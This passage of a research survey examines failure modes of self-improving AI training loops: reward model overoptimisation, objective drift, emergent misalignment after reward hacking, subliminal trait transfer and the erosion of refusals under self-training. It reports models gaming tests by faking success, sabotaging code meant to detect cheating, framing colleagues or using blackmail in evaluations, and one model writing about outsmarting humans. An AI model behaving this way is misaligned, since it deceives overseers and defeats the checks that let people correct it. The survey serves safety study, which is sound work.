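Admitting 5% of the failed tasks can make them a much larger share of the training data. If 900 of 1,000 proposed tasks fail, 45 of them are admitted alongside the 100 good ones and make up 31% of the tasks admitted.

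Validation accuracy was still 0.651 with a 20% leak but only 0.004 with a 40% leak. A broader average over several kinds of task didn't show this collapse. It was 0.329, compared with 0.313 before training. A small leak can also take many steps to reduce accuracy. In another run, the researchers kept the gate strict for 150 steps and then admitted 5% of failed tasks. Accuracy stayed close to that of a fully gated run until step 400, but by step 500 it was 0.481, compared with 0.686 in the fully gated run.

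Even with a strict gate, learning stalled once the solver had exhausted the older tasks. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs entered the pool. Loosening the gate did not help, because there were too few new tasks of suitable difficulty.

### Ranking the checks

The gate and the reward both depend on the quality of the check behind them. The ranking by Chen, Wang and Qu has four levels:

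| Check | What a pass shows | How a bad answer can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The proof follows the formal rules | The formal statement differs from what people meant |
| Program tests | The program works on the tested cases | It fails on a case nobody tested |
| Learned judge | The answer resembles ones the judge scores highly | It exploits the judge's mistakes or biases |
| The model's own confidence or agreement | The model tends to give this answer | The model is confidently wrong |

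Developers use the weaker checks because these cover more kinds of work. A learned judge, such as a language model that grades essays, can assess work that nobody can write a test for. Chen, Wang and Qu cite research in which such judges agreed with people about 80% of the time, but also favoured longer answers and answers like their own. Self-criticism is at the bottom of the ranking, and they describe an experiment in which models criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds. The amount of change in each round fell by 55%, but one outside check in the third round increased it again.

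A higher place in the ranking does not always mean a better training signal. Wilson and colleagues found that a learned reward model matched the direction of true-answer updates less well than majority voting did, because it favoured the same kind of response on every problem. A model's own judgement can also be useful when checking is easy. In tests by He and colleagues on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, models that checked their own arithmetic kept improving, whereas models rewarded for confidence did much worse. The self-checks became less accurate around step 200 before recovering, so they needed monitoring too.

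### Collapse under a true reward

Accuracy can also rise and then collapse when the reward comes from a real pass-or-fail test. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B on competitive programming problems using REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning method. An automatic grader passed or failed each program. The success rate rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200.

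That was a single run, but Lin found the same pattern in repeated, shorter runs with models of three billion and seven billion weights. GRPO, which scales rewards within each group of attempts, raised the larger model's average final success rate from 11.8% to 20.7%, but accuracy still fell by about 17 percentage points from its peak within each 20-step stage. Lin suggests that training narrowed the model to a few patterns that had earned rewards early, though the experiments do not isolate this cause.

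Such a collapse is not inevitable. Shafayat and colleagues' model kept improving with true answers, and Pu and colleagues' fully grounded run stayed stable with its gate in place. Such a collapse is also easier to notice than one under majority voting. Lin's reward was the pass rate itself, so it fell with accuracy, and a developer could see the drop and go back to an earlier version of the model. Under majority voting, the reward keeps rising while accuracy falls, so only a separate test with known answers reveals the problem.

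### What changes with larger models

Most of these experiments used models with 1.5 billion to 8 billion weights on mathematics, science or short programs, but a model of any size can earn full marks for agreement by giving the same answer every time. Size may affect how soon a model learns to do this, but starting ability seems to matter more. In He and colleagues' tests, an untuned Llama model with 8 billion weights failed by step 40, while an untuned Qwen model with 1.5 billion lasted until about step 200. A version of the Qwen model that had already been trained on worked solutions stayed accurate throughout.

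A leading model's majority answer would probably be correct on far more problems at the start, so the model might gain more from voting and fail later, though none of these experiments shows how much later. Developers have most reason to use agreement on problems too hard for people to solve, but for those problems nobody has the known answers that Shafayat and colleagues used to decide when to stop.

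## Why a loop's feedback can part from what people wanted

In objective drift, the gap between what training drives a system to do and what its makers intended grows over successive rounds of training. Suppose the virtual assistant practises writing parking appeals, and a judge model scores the letters, giving firm ones slightly higher marks. After one round the letters are a little firmer, and drivers may like that. After 20 rounds the letters still score well, but they threaten councils with court action over a £30 fine.

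Three other failures can look similar:

- In collapse, ability falls. For example, the assistant may no longer be able to write a sensible appeal about a stolen car.
- In reward hacking, the system exploits a flaw in the reward, perhaps within a single round. If the judge gives full marks to any letter that cites a court case, the assistant may start inventing cases.
- A goal can also go out of date while every check still passes. If the council replaces letters with an online form, the assistant can keep getting better at letters that nobody will read.

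Reward hacking can lead to drift if it gets worse from round to round, but a slight preference is enough to cause drift, even without an obvious flaw. A drifting system may also keep getting more capable, so tests of ability may not reveal the problem.

### The argument for drift

The argument that self-directed loops will drift, much of which appears in Schaul's account of closed systems, has five premises:

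1. The feedback inside the loop is a proxy for what people want.
2. Training finds cases where the proxy and the aim differ.
3. The loop changes its own data, so it comes to use the proxy on cases where nobody tested it.
4. Each round starts from the result of the last.
5. Learning uses the feedback to correct behaviour, but cannot correct the feedback itself.

If all five hold, the gap should tend to widen as training goes on. How well they hold depends on the loop.

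### What an exact check leaves out

A proof checker is the best counterexample to the claim that feedback is only a proxy, because it is nearly exact about whether a proof is valid. But it does not measure which theorems matter. In Schaul's imagined system, every new proof of a listed statement earns one point, so proving the Riemann hypothesis earns no more than solving an easy exercise. The agent could earn thousands of points without ever attempting the theorem the observer wants, which would waste computing power even though the proofs would be sound.

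People can narrow the gap by choosing the statements themselves. They could also ask a model which problems are worth working on, but models are much less reliable at this than a proof checker is at checking proofs. Chen, Wang and Qu cite SoundnessBench, a test built from 1,099 research proposals with reviewers' scores. Twelve leading models tested on it were too optimistic about the proposals' soundness.

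### Pushing hard on a learned judge

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when training exploits the difference between a proxy and the aim. Their proxy was a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Collecting enough human preferences would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model with six billion weights stood in for people. The researchers trained proxies of three million to three billion weights on the gold model's choices, then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored them.

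The gold score first rose and then fell, even as the proxy score went on rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For reinforcement learning, the gold score fitted

R = d(α − β log d).

For best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, it fitted

R = d(α − βd).

Here α sets the initial rate of improvement and β sets how quickly the proxy's flaws cancel it. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the best-of-n score peaks with a gain of 1 at d = 2, which means choosing from about 150 answers. Choosing from about 22,000 answers raises d to 3 but lowers the gain to 0.75, so selecting more strictly by the proxy makes the chosen answers worse.

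Random noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall. If the noise is independent of true quality, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, half of any gain in the proxy score is a gain in true quality, so true quality keeps rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers tend to be better among those it learned from, the proxy rewards length, and training then produces answers far longer than anyone wants. This fits the premise that a loop uses its proxy to score kinds of answers on which it hasn't been tested.

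*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that learn from preferences without training a separate reward model, and showed that the reinforcement-learning formula describes them too. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the safe amount of training depends on the amount of human data. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that developers allow, the true gain grows roughly in proportion to

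√min(log M, K).

M comparisons cover at most 2M answers and, in this model, give no information about the rest. If quality follows a normal distribution, the best of N answers is about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M, so developers can usefully allow twice the divergence, but the possible gain rises by only about 41%. Each extra unit of divergence, K, requires about 2.7 times as many comparisons. The formula closely fitted experiments with a 70-billion-weight gold model and proxies of up to four billion weights.

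A loop that keeps training against a judge built from a fixed set of comparisons will therefore run out of useful guidance. A loop with a verifier is not limited in the same way, because the verifier keeps adding new information.

These experiments may understate the problem in two ways. They treat the gold model as the truth, but real people can prefer an answer that only looks right. Gao and colleagues cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. They also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and that their curves might not hold for models that could. Today's leading models are far more capable than the GPT-3 models they used.

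### Limits on change and fresh starts

Developers can slow drift by limiting how far each round moves the model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a penalty on KL divergence had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. The penalty prevented some over-optimisation but did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting model. If each round starts from the previous round's model, a limit on each round does not limit the total change, so 30 small steps can move the model far from where it started.

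Fresh labels help more. Gao and colleagues predicted that splitting a total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would raise the gold score by βd log k, so going from one round to two would help as much as going from two to four. The prediction assumes α and β stay the same in every round.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested repeated rounds using a language model with 410 million weights and a larger gold model in place of people. In each of four rounds, the gold model compared new answers from the latest language model, and the researchers trained a new reward model on the results. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed, especially when they kept the labels from all earlier rounds. At a KL divergence above about 200, the first round's gold score fell below zero, while the scores for methods that had been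 through four rounds stayed positive. Gains became small after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained.

Starting each round from the original fine-tuned model was also the most reliable choice. Models trained onward from the latest version failed to recover from early over-optimisation, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the last two rounds. So the premise that each round starts from the last depends on a design choice, which developers can change. Restarting gives up some of the progress that continued training might have made, but developers keep the better reward model.

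### Whether small errors add up

A simple model shows why people worry about many rounds. Suppose the makers of a system have 100 requirements for its behaviour. In each round, training has a 2% chance of breaking each requirement that still holds, independently of the others, and nothing ever repairs a broken one. After 30 rounds, the expected share that still holds is

0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has made a similar calculation for successive generations of AI systems. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*, he calculates that a method that is 99.9% accurate would fall to about 95% accuracy after 50 generations and about 60% after 500.

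The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends heavily on assuming that nothing repairs the errors. If each round also restored a tenth of the broken requirements, the share of requirements still met would settle at about 83%.

Errors can also cancel or reinforce each other. Suppose the firmness of the assistant's letters changes by one point a round. After 30 rounds, the letters will typically be about √30 ≈ 5.5 points from where they started if the direction is random, but 30 points away if a biased judge pushes the same way every time. Errors are more likely to point the same way in a loop that uses one judge throughout. Similarly, wrong votes did the most damage when they followed a fixed rule.

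There is little direct evidence about which happens in practice. In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B improve its work on 189 tasks in coding, mathematics and truthfulness over up to 20 cycles. Their "Goal Drift Index" was flat or falling on 121 tasks and rising on 68, so drift did not simply accumulate. But the index measures changes in the model's text, such as its meaning, vocabulary and structure, and these can change while the model's aims stay the same. The paper also gives two conflicting figures, 27.5% and 91.5%, for the share of tasks that settled within the 20-cycle limit.

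OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a clearer case, in which errors reinforced each other across several generations of deployed models. The company had used a reward to encourage ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it later audited, this reward scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problems. Training made such answers more common, even when the Nerdy setting was off. Some of the models' answers then went into the data for later fine-tuning, which could strengthen the pattern. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%.

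People ran each stage of training, so this was not a closed loop. The habit was mostly harmless, but the same mechanism could spread a preference that matters more. User complaints about the model's manner, rather than a drop in test scores, led OpenAI to investigate. The company found the cause only after a later model showed the habit more strongly. It removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and ended up with the habit too.

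Schaul suggests that unwanted behaviour may be much easier to detect afterwards than to prevent by design, so a system could try many kinds of practice and keep those that proved useful overall. The goblin example partly supports this, because anyone who thought to look could count how often the word appeared. A growing tendency to sound too certain would be harder to detect, and detection is less useful if the next model has already learned the same habit.

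### An automated run that stopped trusting its own score

*A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that an automated system corrected part of its own feedback. The system, built at Amazon, ran the later stages of training for a 30-billion-weight Nemotron model over several weeks as part of a public contest based on logic puzzles. In each of four rounds, seven AI agents tried different changes to the training data and settings, while an eighth ran the original setup for comparison. Another agent then used the results to rewrite the search instructions for the next round.

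The system had two measures of success. It calculated a development score internally, while the contest's public leaderboard supplied an outside score.

| Round | Main approach | Development score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Original setup, written by people | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | Improve basic training settings | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | Combine improvements and check for noise | 0.84 | 0.84 |
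| 3 | Raise the development score | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | Look for changes that carry over to the leaderboard | 0.89 | 0.86 |

In round 3, the agents focused on equation puzzles, the weakest area, and raised the score there from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82. The overall development score reached a record, but the leaderboard score barely moved. When the system gave equation puzzles less weight, their development score fell but the leaderboard score did not. The agents were therefore given new instructions to look for changes that might lower the development score while raising the leaderboard score. The final model scored 0.86, compared with 0.87 for the best human entry, and ranked eighth of about 4,000.

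Shi and colleagues describe this as discovery because the system changed what it counted as evidence. However, people had decided which score to believe before the run, in a "constitution" that the agents could not edit. It made the leaderboard authoritative and instructed the system to use the gap between the two scores as a signal. The system itself detected that the gap had become important and found a sensible response.

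The result still weakens the premise that learning cannot correct its own feedback. A system can correct an inner proxy if it has a better measure to compare the proxy with. Without the leaderboard, round 3 would have looked like the best round. But the leaderboard is itself a proxy for good reasoning, and if it were the wrong target, nothing in the run could have shown that.

This is one run that nobody has repeated, and the last gain, from 0.85 to 0.86, is small enough that chance may have contributed. The design probably also helped. Every round started from the same human-checked setup, and the system carried forward its search instructions and findings but not the trained model, so errors in the weights could not build up from round to round.

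### Training the evaluator alongside the model

As a model improves, its answers become less and less like those a fixed evaluator was trained on. Several research groups have therefore begun to improve the evaluator alongside the model. A survey by Chen, Wang and Qu found at least five independent versions of this idea in work from 2026. In one, a model writes tests that develop together with the code they check. In another, the evaluation criteria change during the search. The survey leaves open whether such methods prevent a model from confirming its own mistakes or only shift the problem to the evaluator.

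Whether an evaluator improves with retraining depends largely on where it gets its new information. Wolf and colleagues' reward models improved because the gold model supplied fresh labels in every round. An evaluator for computer programs could similarly learn from running them. But if the judge of parking letters retrains only on letters it has already scored highly, it may come to treat threats as normal. It will agree with the assistant more and more as both move away from what drivers want, and the loop's own measures would show the two working well together.

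Training without outside labels can still improve an evaluator for a time, as it did for Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding model, but that model was first trained on grading examples that matched people's rankings. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* that the outcome of a single self-rewarding update depends critically on the quality of the initial model. The method is therefore harder to trust on tasks where the initial model judges poorly, which are the tasks where developers would most like the evaluator to improve.

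*Verify by Doing* (2026) improves an agent and its evaluator together without external feedback. It uses benchmark scores only offline, to measure the result, and compares this method with a version that uses the scores to guide its updates. Keeping the scores out of the loop makes them a better test of whether the agent and evaluator have gone wrong together, because a score that guides the updates becomes another proxy that the system can over-optimise.

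### Goals that go out of date

An evaluator can stay accurate by its original standard and still become useless if that standard no longer matters. Chen, Wang and Qu call this frame lock-in. They point out that other failures show up in quantities a loop already tracks. When variety collapses, for example, the outputs become more alike. But if the council stops accepting letters, the assistant's practice letters can remain varied and correct under the old rules. Detecting the problem requires outside information, such as the council's new instructions or a complaint from a driver who never got a reply.

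Here the world has changed and the system has not, so some protections against drift can make things worse. A penalty on change keeps the assistant closer to its old behaviour. Returning to the original model each round restores its original assumptions, and a constitution that agents cannot edit preserves outdated instructions along with good ones. Developers therefore need some way to revise the fixed parts of a loop, even though those parts protect against drift because they are fixed.

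The evidence on outdated goals is limited. Chen, Wang and Qu cite a study in which records of earlier failures helped research agents make faster progress, but could also keep a capable agent from trying a different approach. They also cite a warning that automated scientists may choose problems that are easy to measure over ones that matter.

One proposal is to give systems deliberately outdated objectives and test whether they detect this. Researchers could measure how much evidence a system needs before it reassesses its goal, or whether it will abandon a line of work while its score is still rising. In July 2026, the proposal's proponents wrote that such a benchmark could be built but did not exist. Passing it would not make a system safe to set its own goals, because a system that can replace an outdated goal might also replace a good one.

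## Unwanted behaviour that appears as a side effect of training

A self-directed learning loop can produce behaviour nobody intended even when its reward is accurate and its data is harmless. Training changes weights that many behaviours share, so practising one skill can also change other behaviours. Researchers have found agents that keep a skill but use it for the wrong goal, models that misbehave widely after learning to cheat at one thing, and models that pick up another model's preferences by training on lists of numbers it generated. Self-training can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

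### A skill that carries over without its goal

Suppose a virtual assistant invents its own practice cases, and in every one the driver wants to fight the fine. Doing what the driver wants and getting the fine cancelled then earn the same reward, so the assistant could learn either goal. If it learns to get fines cancelled, the problem appears only when a driver asks how to pay and the assistant writes an appeal.

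*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still handled the obstacles well but often ran past the coin to the end. The paper calls this goal misgeneralisation. It differs from negative transfer because the training did make the agent better at getting through new levels.

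The reward was correct throughout, since the agent received it only for reaching the coin, but in the training levels the coin was always at the end. Moving the coin in a small share of those levels made the failure much less common, but someone had to think of the wrong goal first. A proposer rewarded for difficulty might find such cases on its own, if the grader can recognise the failure. However, the Absolute Zero Reasoner's formula gives the proposer no reward for a task that the solver always fails, so it would not reward the clearest cases.

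CoinRun is a simple game, and the agent was a small network by today's standards. The experiment shows that an agent can competently pursue a goal its developers did not intend, but not how often this happens in language models.

### Cheating that spreads to other behaviour

In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. They trained a model on coding exercises from the company's real training process, choosing ones in which a program could pass the tests without solving the problem, for example by exiting with a code that signals success before any test had run. They told the model about such tricks, either in its instructions or through invented documents added to its training text. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it whenever the tests passed.

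After the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other situations. It cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its developers' aims. In 12% of trials on one safety-research task, it tried to sabotage code meant to detect cheating. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow fault produces harmful behaviour in unrelated settings. A likely reason is that pretraining text links cheating with other kinds of bad conduct, so rewarding cheating makes the others more likely.

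*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, by Yudelson and Ivanov, summarises three remedies that worked: preventing the cheating, giving the model varied safety training, and inoculation prompting. The safety training had to be varied because training on ordinary chats improved the model's behaviour in conversation but left it misbehaving when it carried out tasks on its own. Inoculation prompting tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this exercise. The model still learns to cheat, but cheating no longer means breaking the rules, so there is less bad conduct to generalise. In Anthropic's experiments, inoculation prompting cut the wider misalignment by 75% to 90%.

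*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced the main result with the open-weight model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. It used 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so an honest solution would fail. The misalignment score averaged ten measures, including whether the model would use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system or frame a colleague for a compliance violation. Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat, but with inoculation prompting it stayed close to the level of models that never learned to cheat.

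The researchers also tried to inoculate the model by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model appeared to accept this view and defended it in debate. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without the documents. The model's stated opinion of cheating was therefore a poor guide to how learning to cheat would affect it.

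Other replications found weaker effects or none. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute, reports results for four open models with 7 billion to 120 billion weights. All four learned to cheat when the instructions described the tricks, but the most misaligned models in that setting had overall misalignment rates of only 4.0% to 6.4%. Results also varied greatly between tests. One 7-billion-weight model that had learned the tricks from documents framed a colleague in 65% of trials, but gave misaligned answers to only 5.5% of direct questions about its aims. Jose and Stastny report that this replication found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting.

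Yudelson and Ivanov trained two large models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on a wider range of programming tasks without telling them about any tricks. Both models found their own. GPT-OSS replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success, and often wrote "let's cheat" before starting. It also cheated more on unfamiliar tasks, but neither model became broadly misaligned. Telling a model that cheating was terrible and then rewarding it for cheating did not cause broad misalignment either.

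The two models can become misaligned through other kinds of training, as both did after supervised fine-tuning in a separate test. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that varied practice taught the models a collection of tricks rather than a general character. They also think that documents about reward hacking may encourage a model to treat it as a single trait with a bad reputation. Neither explanation has direct experimental support, and Yudelson and Ivanov's training may have been too short or poorly tuned. Together, the studies show that cheating can spread into broader misconduct but does not reliably do so.

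Self-directed loops could create the conditions for this by accident. If a proposer writes a task with a faulty test, the solver can earn the reward only by cheating, as in Jose and Stastny's experiment. The Absolute Zero Reasoner reduces this risk by having the interpreter calculate the correct answers, a protection that is missing when a loop lets the model write its own tests.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies for emergent misalignment can hide it behind contextual triggers, so a model may look safe in ordinary tests but still misbehave when given a particular kind of prompt.

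### Preferences in lists of numbers

Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered a kind of transfer they called subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed any reply containing anything other than correctly formatted numbers, then fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student never saw the instruction about owls, yet with GPT-4.1 nano, the share of answers naming the owl as its favourite animal rose from 12% to about 60%.

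The method that passed on a harmless preference for owls also passed on worse traits. When the teacher was a model that had become misaligned, the researchers also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student still gave misaligned answers to almost 10% of ordinary questions, whereas the original model gave none.

Filtering failed because no single example contained the trait. The teacher's preference slightly changed which numbers it chose, and the student learned this pattern from thousands of lists. The usual design, as *Mechanist* (2026) describes it, discards every example whose meaning might relate to the trait, but the student still learns the trait from the rest.

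*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) states that the effect requires the teacher and student to come from the same base model. A toy model with two weights, u and v, shows why. Suppose its output on number tasks is u + v and its preference for owls is u. The teacher's u is higher by 1, so its number outputs are also higher by 1. A student that starts from the original weights is trained to match those outputs. Gradient descent, the usual training method, raises u and v equally until their sum has gone up by 1, so u rises by 0.5. The student gains half of the teacher's extra preference for owls, although it trained only on numbers.

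Cloud and colleagues proved a general version. In the simplest case, let δ be the small change that turned the shared starting model into the teacher, and let J describe how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. If the student trains to reduce its squared difference from the teacher's outputs, its first step is Δ = ηJᵀJδ, where η is the step size. Therefore

δ · Δ = η‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0.

The student's step never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the training examples are about. A student with different starting weights would have a different J, so matching the same numbers could move it in an unrelated direction. The result applies only to a small step and does not show how large the effect is.

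### How fragile the effect is

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that subliminal learning depends heavily on the training method. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights fixed and training a small addition to them. The addition's rank determines its size. For a 4,096 by 4,096 block of weights, LoRA with a rank of 8 trains about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

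In one test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct named the wolf as its favourite animal in 8.9% of answers before training. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, the share was 20.8% at rank 8 and 50.4% at rank 32, but only 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the standard opening instruction, which tells the model that it is Qwen. When the test left out that instruction, the share at rank 32 fell from 50.4% to 12.9%.

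This makes subliminal learning look less likely in large training runs that update every weight, at least for simple preferences. But Nief and colleagues worked with small open models, and OpenAI does not publish how it fine-tunes the GPT models that showed the effect most clearly. A test could also miss a trait that appears only with instructions the test does not use.

Other work has clarified the mechanism but not produced a complete defence. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes research that traced most of the transfer to a few "divergence tokens", where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. Leaving these out of training mostly removes the effect, but finding them requires comparing the teacher with one that has another trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested preferences for 30 colours and found that a teacher's preference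 could also strengthen similar ones in the student. Testing only for the teacher's exact preference could therefore miss part of the change.

### When a model learns from its own output

A model that trains on its own output automatically meets the condition that teacher and student share a starting point. However, if they are exactly the same model, δ is zero and there is nothing new to pass on. An existing trait may persist, but this mechanism won't strengthen it; any strengthening would have to come from how the loop selects or rewards the data.

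The risk is greater when the model that writes the data differs from the one that learns from it. In STaR, for example, the latest model writes the reasoning, but each round of training starts from the original model. This discards unwanted changes in the weights, though the latest model's reasoning could bring some of them back. Instructions given to the model that writes the data can also introduce unwanted behaviour. If the assistant writes practice letters while told to act as a ruthless negotiator, a copy trained on the letters may become more ruthless even if the letters look polite.

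These are predictions from the mechanism, because the subliminal-learning experiments did not run self-directed loops. The experiments do suggest that checking the text of self-generated data is not enough. One proposed defence compares several datasets for the same task and suppresses traits that only a minority of them carry. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) points out that this stops a model from expressing the trait but not from learning it. In a loop where one model writes all the data, there may also be no clean majority to compare with.

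### Safety scores after self-training

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) looked for side effects in systems that already train themselves. It tested the published Absolute Zero models before and after self-play. HarmBench and SALAD-Bench measure how often a model responds safely to harmful requests, and RedCode-Gen measures how often it refuses to write malicious code. The table gives the scores before and after training, in per cent.

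| Absolute Zero model | HarmBench | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, 7 billion weights | 64.0 → 59.5 | 75.4 → 69.2 | – |
| General, 14 billion weights | 64.8 → 57.0 | 78.2 → 70.8 | – |
| Coder, 7 billion weights | 70.5 → 63.5 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Coder, 14 billion weights | 66.5 → 60.8 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

Every score fell. Chance could explain the smallest drop on HarmBench, which has only 400 requests, but the drops on SALAD-Bench, which has more than 21,000, are far too large to be chance. Shao and colleagues also repeated the training of the two smaller models for 200 steps, testing them every ten, and found that the models' safety scores declined gradually.

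It is less clear what the models lost, because all four started from base models, which had little safety training to forget. A base model may give a safe response because it learned to refuse from its pretraining text, or because it misunderstood the request and wrote something useless. If self-play makes the model better at answering questions in general, the model will also answer more of the harmful ones. A lower safety score would then mean that the model had become more dangerous, but not that it had lost a safeguard. This explanation works less well for RedCode-Gen, which counts refusals directly. The smaller coder model refused about 50 of the benchmark's 160 requests before self-play and only one afterwards.

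AgentGen is a better test of whether training weakens safeguards, because it started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which had already received safety training. The method generates environments and planning tasks, then trains the model on attempts to complete them. The model's safety score also fell, on a benchmark with 2,000 cases.

Shao and colleagues found a similar change in SEAgent, which learns to use a computer by practising on tasks it sets itself. The original model refused to insert a horrific picture into a video to frighten viewers, but the trained model did it. The share of risky tasks completed unsafely rose from 39.5% before training to 55.3% after. SEAgent had also become much better at ordinary computer tasks, which probably explains part of the rise, but not why it stopped refusing the video request.

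In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) tested self-training on three small models that had already learned to refuse. Before training, the models refused 96% to 99% of 520 harmful requests. After 500 steps of EVOL-RL, a method that uses self-generated reasoning problems, the Qwen model refused 69.9%, Gemma 75.4% and Llama 72.1%. The Absolute Zero method caused a similar decline. These losses are much larger than most of those Shao and colleagues measured in base models, and a poor initial ability to refuse cannot explain them. Most of the decline came in the first 200 steps, and the rates then settled at around 70% to 75%.

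### What the loop itself adds

A fall in safety after self-play does not show that self-play is the cause, because other kinds of training can have the same effect. Shao and colleagues cite earlier research in which ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data weakened refusals. Reinforcement learning on human-written mathematics problems also weakened refusals in the Qwen model used by Cheng, Huang and colleagues.

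Shao and colleagues used the smaller coder model to compare self-play with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. They collected the problems the model had solved correctly during self-play and fine-tuned the original model on them. They found no harmful content in this data, but fine-tuning on it did more damage than self-play had. Self-play lowered the original model's HarmBench score from 70.5% to 63.5%, while fine-tuning lowered it to 52.25%.

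This fits the evidence that training on a model's current answers preserves old abilities better than training on a fixed set. But the comparison changes the training method as well as removing the loop, so it does not isolate the effect of letting a model choose its own problems. None of these studies ran the experiment that would, which is to train two copies of a model by reinforcement learning for the same number of steps, one on human-written problems and the other on problems it invents.

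There is good evidence that self-training can weaken refusals, but little evidence that it does so more than other training of the same length. A self-training loop could still cause more harm in practice if it runs for longer or if nobody checks the model between rounds. A proposer that writes only programming puzzles also gives the model no practice at refusing, whereas human-written data can include examples of it.

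Two partial remedies support the idea that the missing practice matters. Shao and colleagues trained the smaller general model on 1,000 pairs of safer and less safe answers after self-play. This raised its HarmBench score from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the original 64.0%. Liu, Fu and Ho added a safety reward during self-training, which slowed the loss of refusals but reduced the gains in reasoning.

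Their own method instead identifies the internal features that contribute most to refusals, less than 2% of the total, and adds a training penalty for changing them. Switching these features off in the Llama model cut its refusal rate from 96.2% to 48.7%, while changing the same number of random features had no consistent effect. With the penalty, all three models still refused more than 95% of harmful requests, and their reasoning improved about as much as it did without the penalty.

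The result is promising but needs replication. The paper gives the penalty's strength as 0.1 in one place and 0.8 in another, and reports a refusal rate of only around 90% at 0.5. At 0.8, the model could also refuse up to 18% of harmless requests.

### The "uh-oh moment"

During self-play in the Absolute Zero experiments, the version based on Llama 3.1 wrote in its reasoning about trying to outsmart "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues called this an "uh-oh moment" and said that such systems still need oversight.

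We cannot tell from this single observation how often the model wrote such things, whether they affected its behaviour, or whether the original Llama model would have written them too. The reward depended on the code and the answers, so it did not specifically favour the remark. The observation is a good reason to read what a model writes during self-play, but it is very weak evidence that self-play gives models hostile aims.

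In an online discussion of the paper, one commenter suggested a more specific danger. A solver might fail some tasks because it tends to refuse them, such as tasks that involve breaking into a computer. The proposer could be rewarded for setting these tasks because they appear usefully difficult, and the solver would earn more reward by refusing less. Repeated training could then weaken refusals without anyone intending it. This follows from how the rewards work, but Shao and colleagues found only harmless coding tasks when they checked the data, so it probably doesn't explain the losses they measured.

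### Experience without training

A model can also start refusing fewer malicious requests without any change to its weights. Shao and colleagues tested SE-Agent, a programming system that writes down strategies from past attempts and reads them before later tasks. The system used Qwen3-Coder-480B, a much larger model than those in the self-play experiments, and built up its notes over three rounds of ordinary software repairs. It refused 99.4% of the malicious requests in RedCode-Gen without the notes and 54.4% with them.

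The number of refusals fell from 159 of the 160 requests to 87. The attack success rate rose by less, from 0.6% to 20.6%, because many of the replies that were no longer refusals did not produce working malicious code. Unlike forgetting, this loss is easy to reverse because the model's weights are unchanged, and deleting the notes should restore its earlier behaviour.

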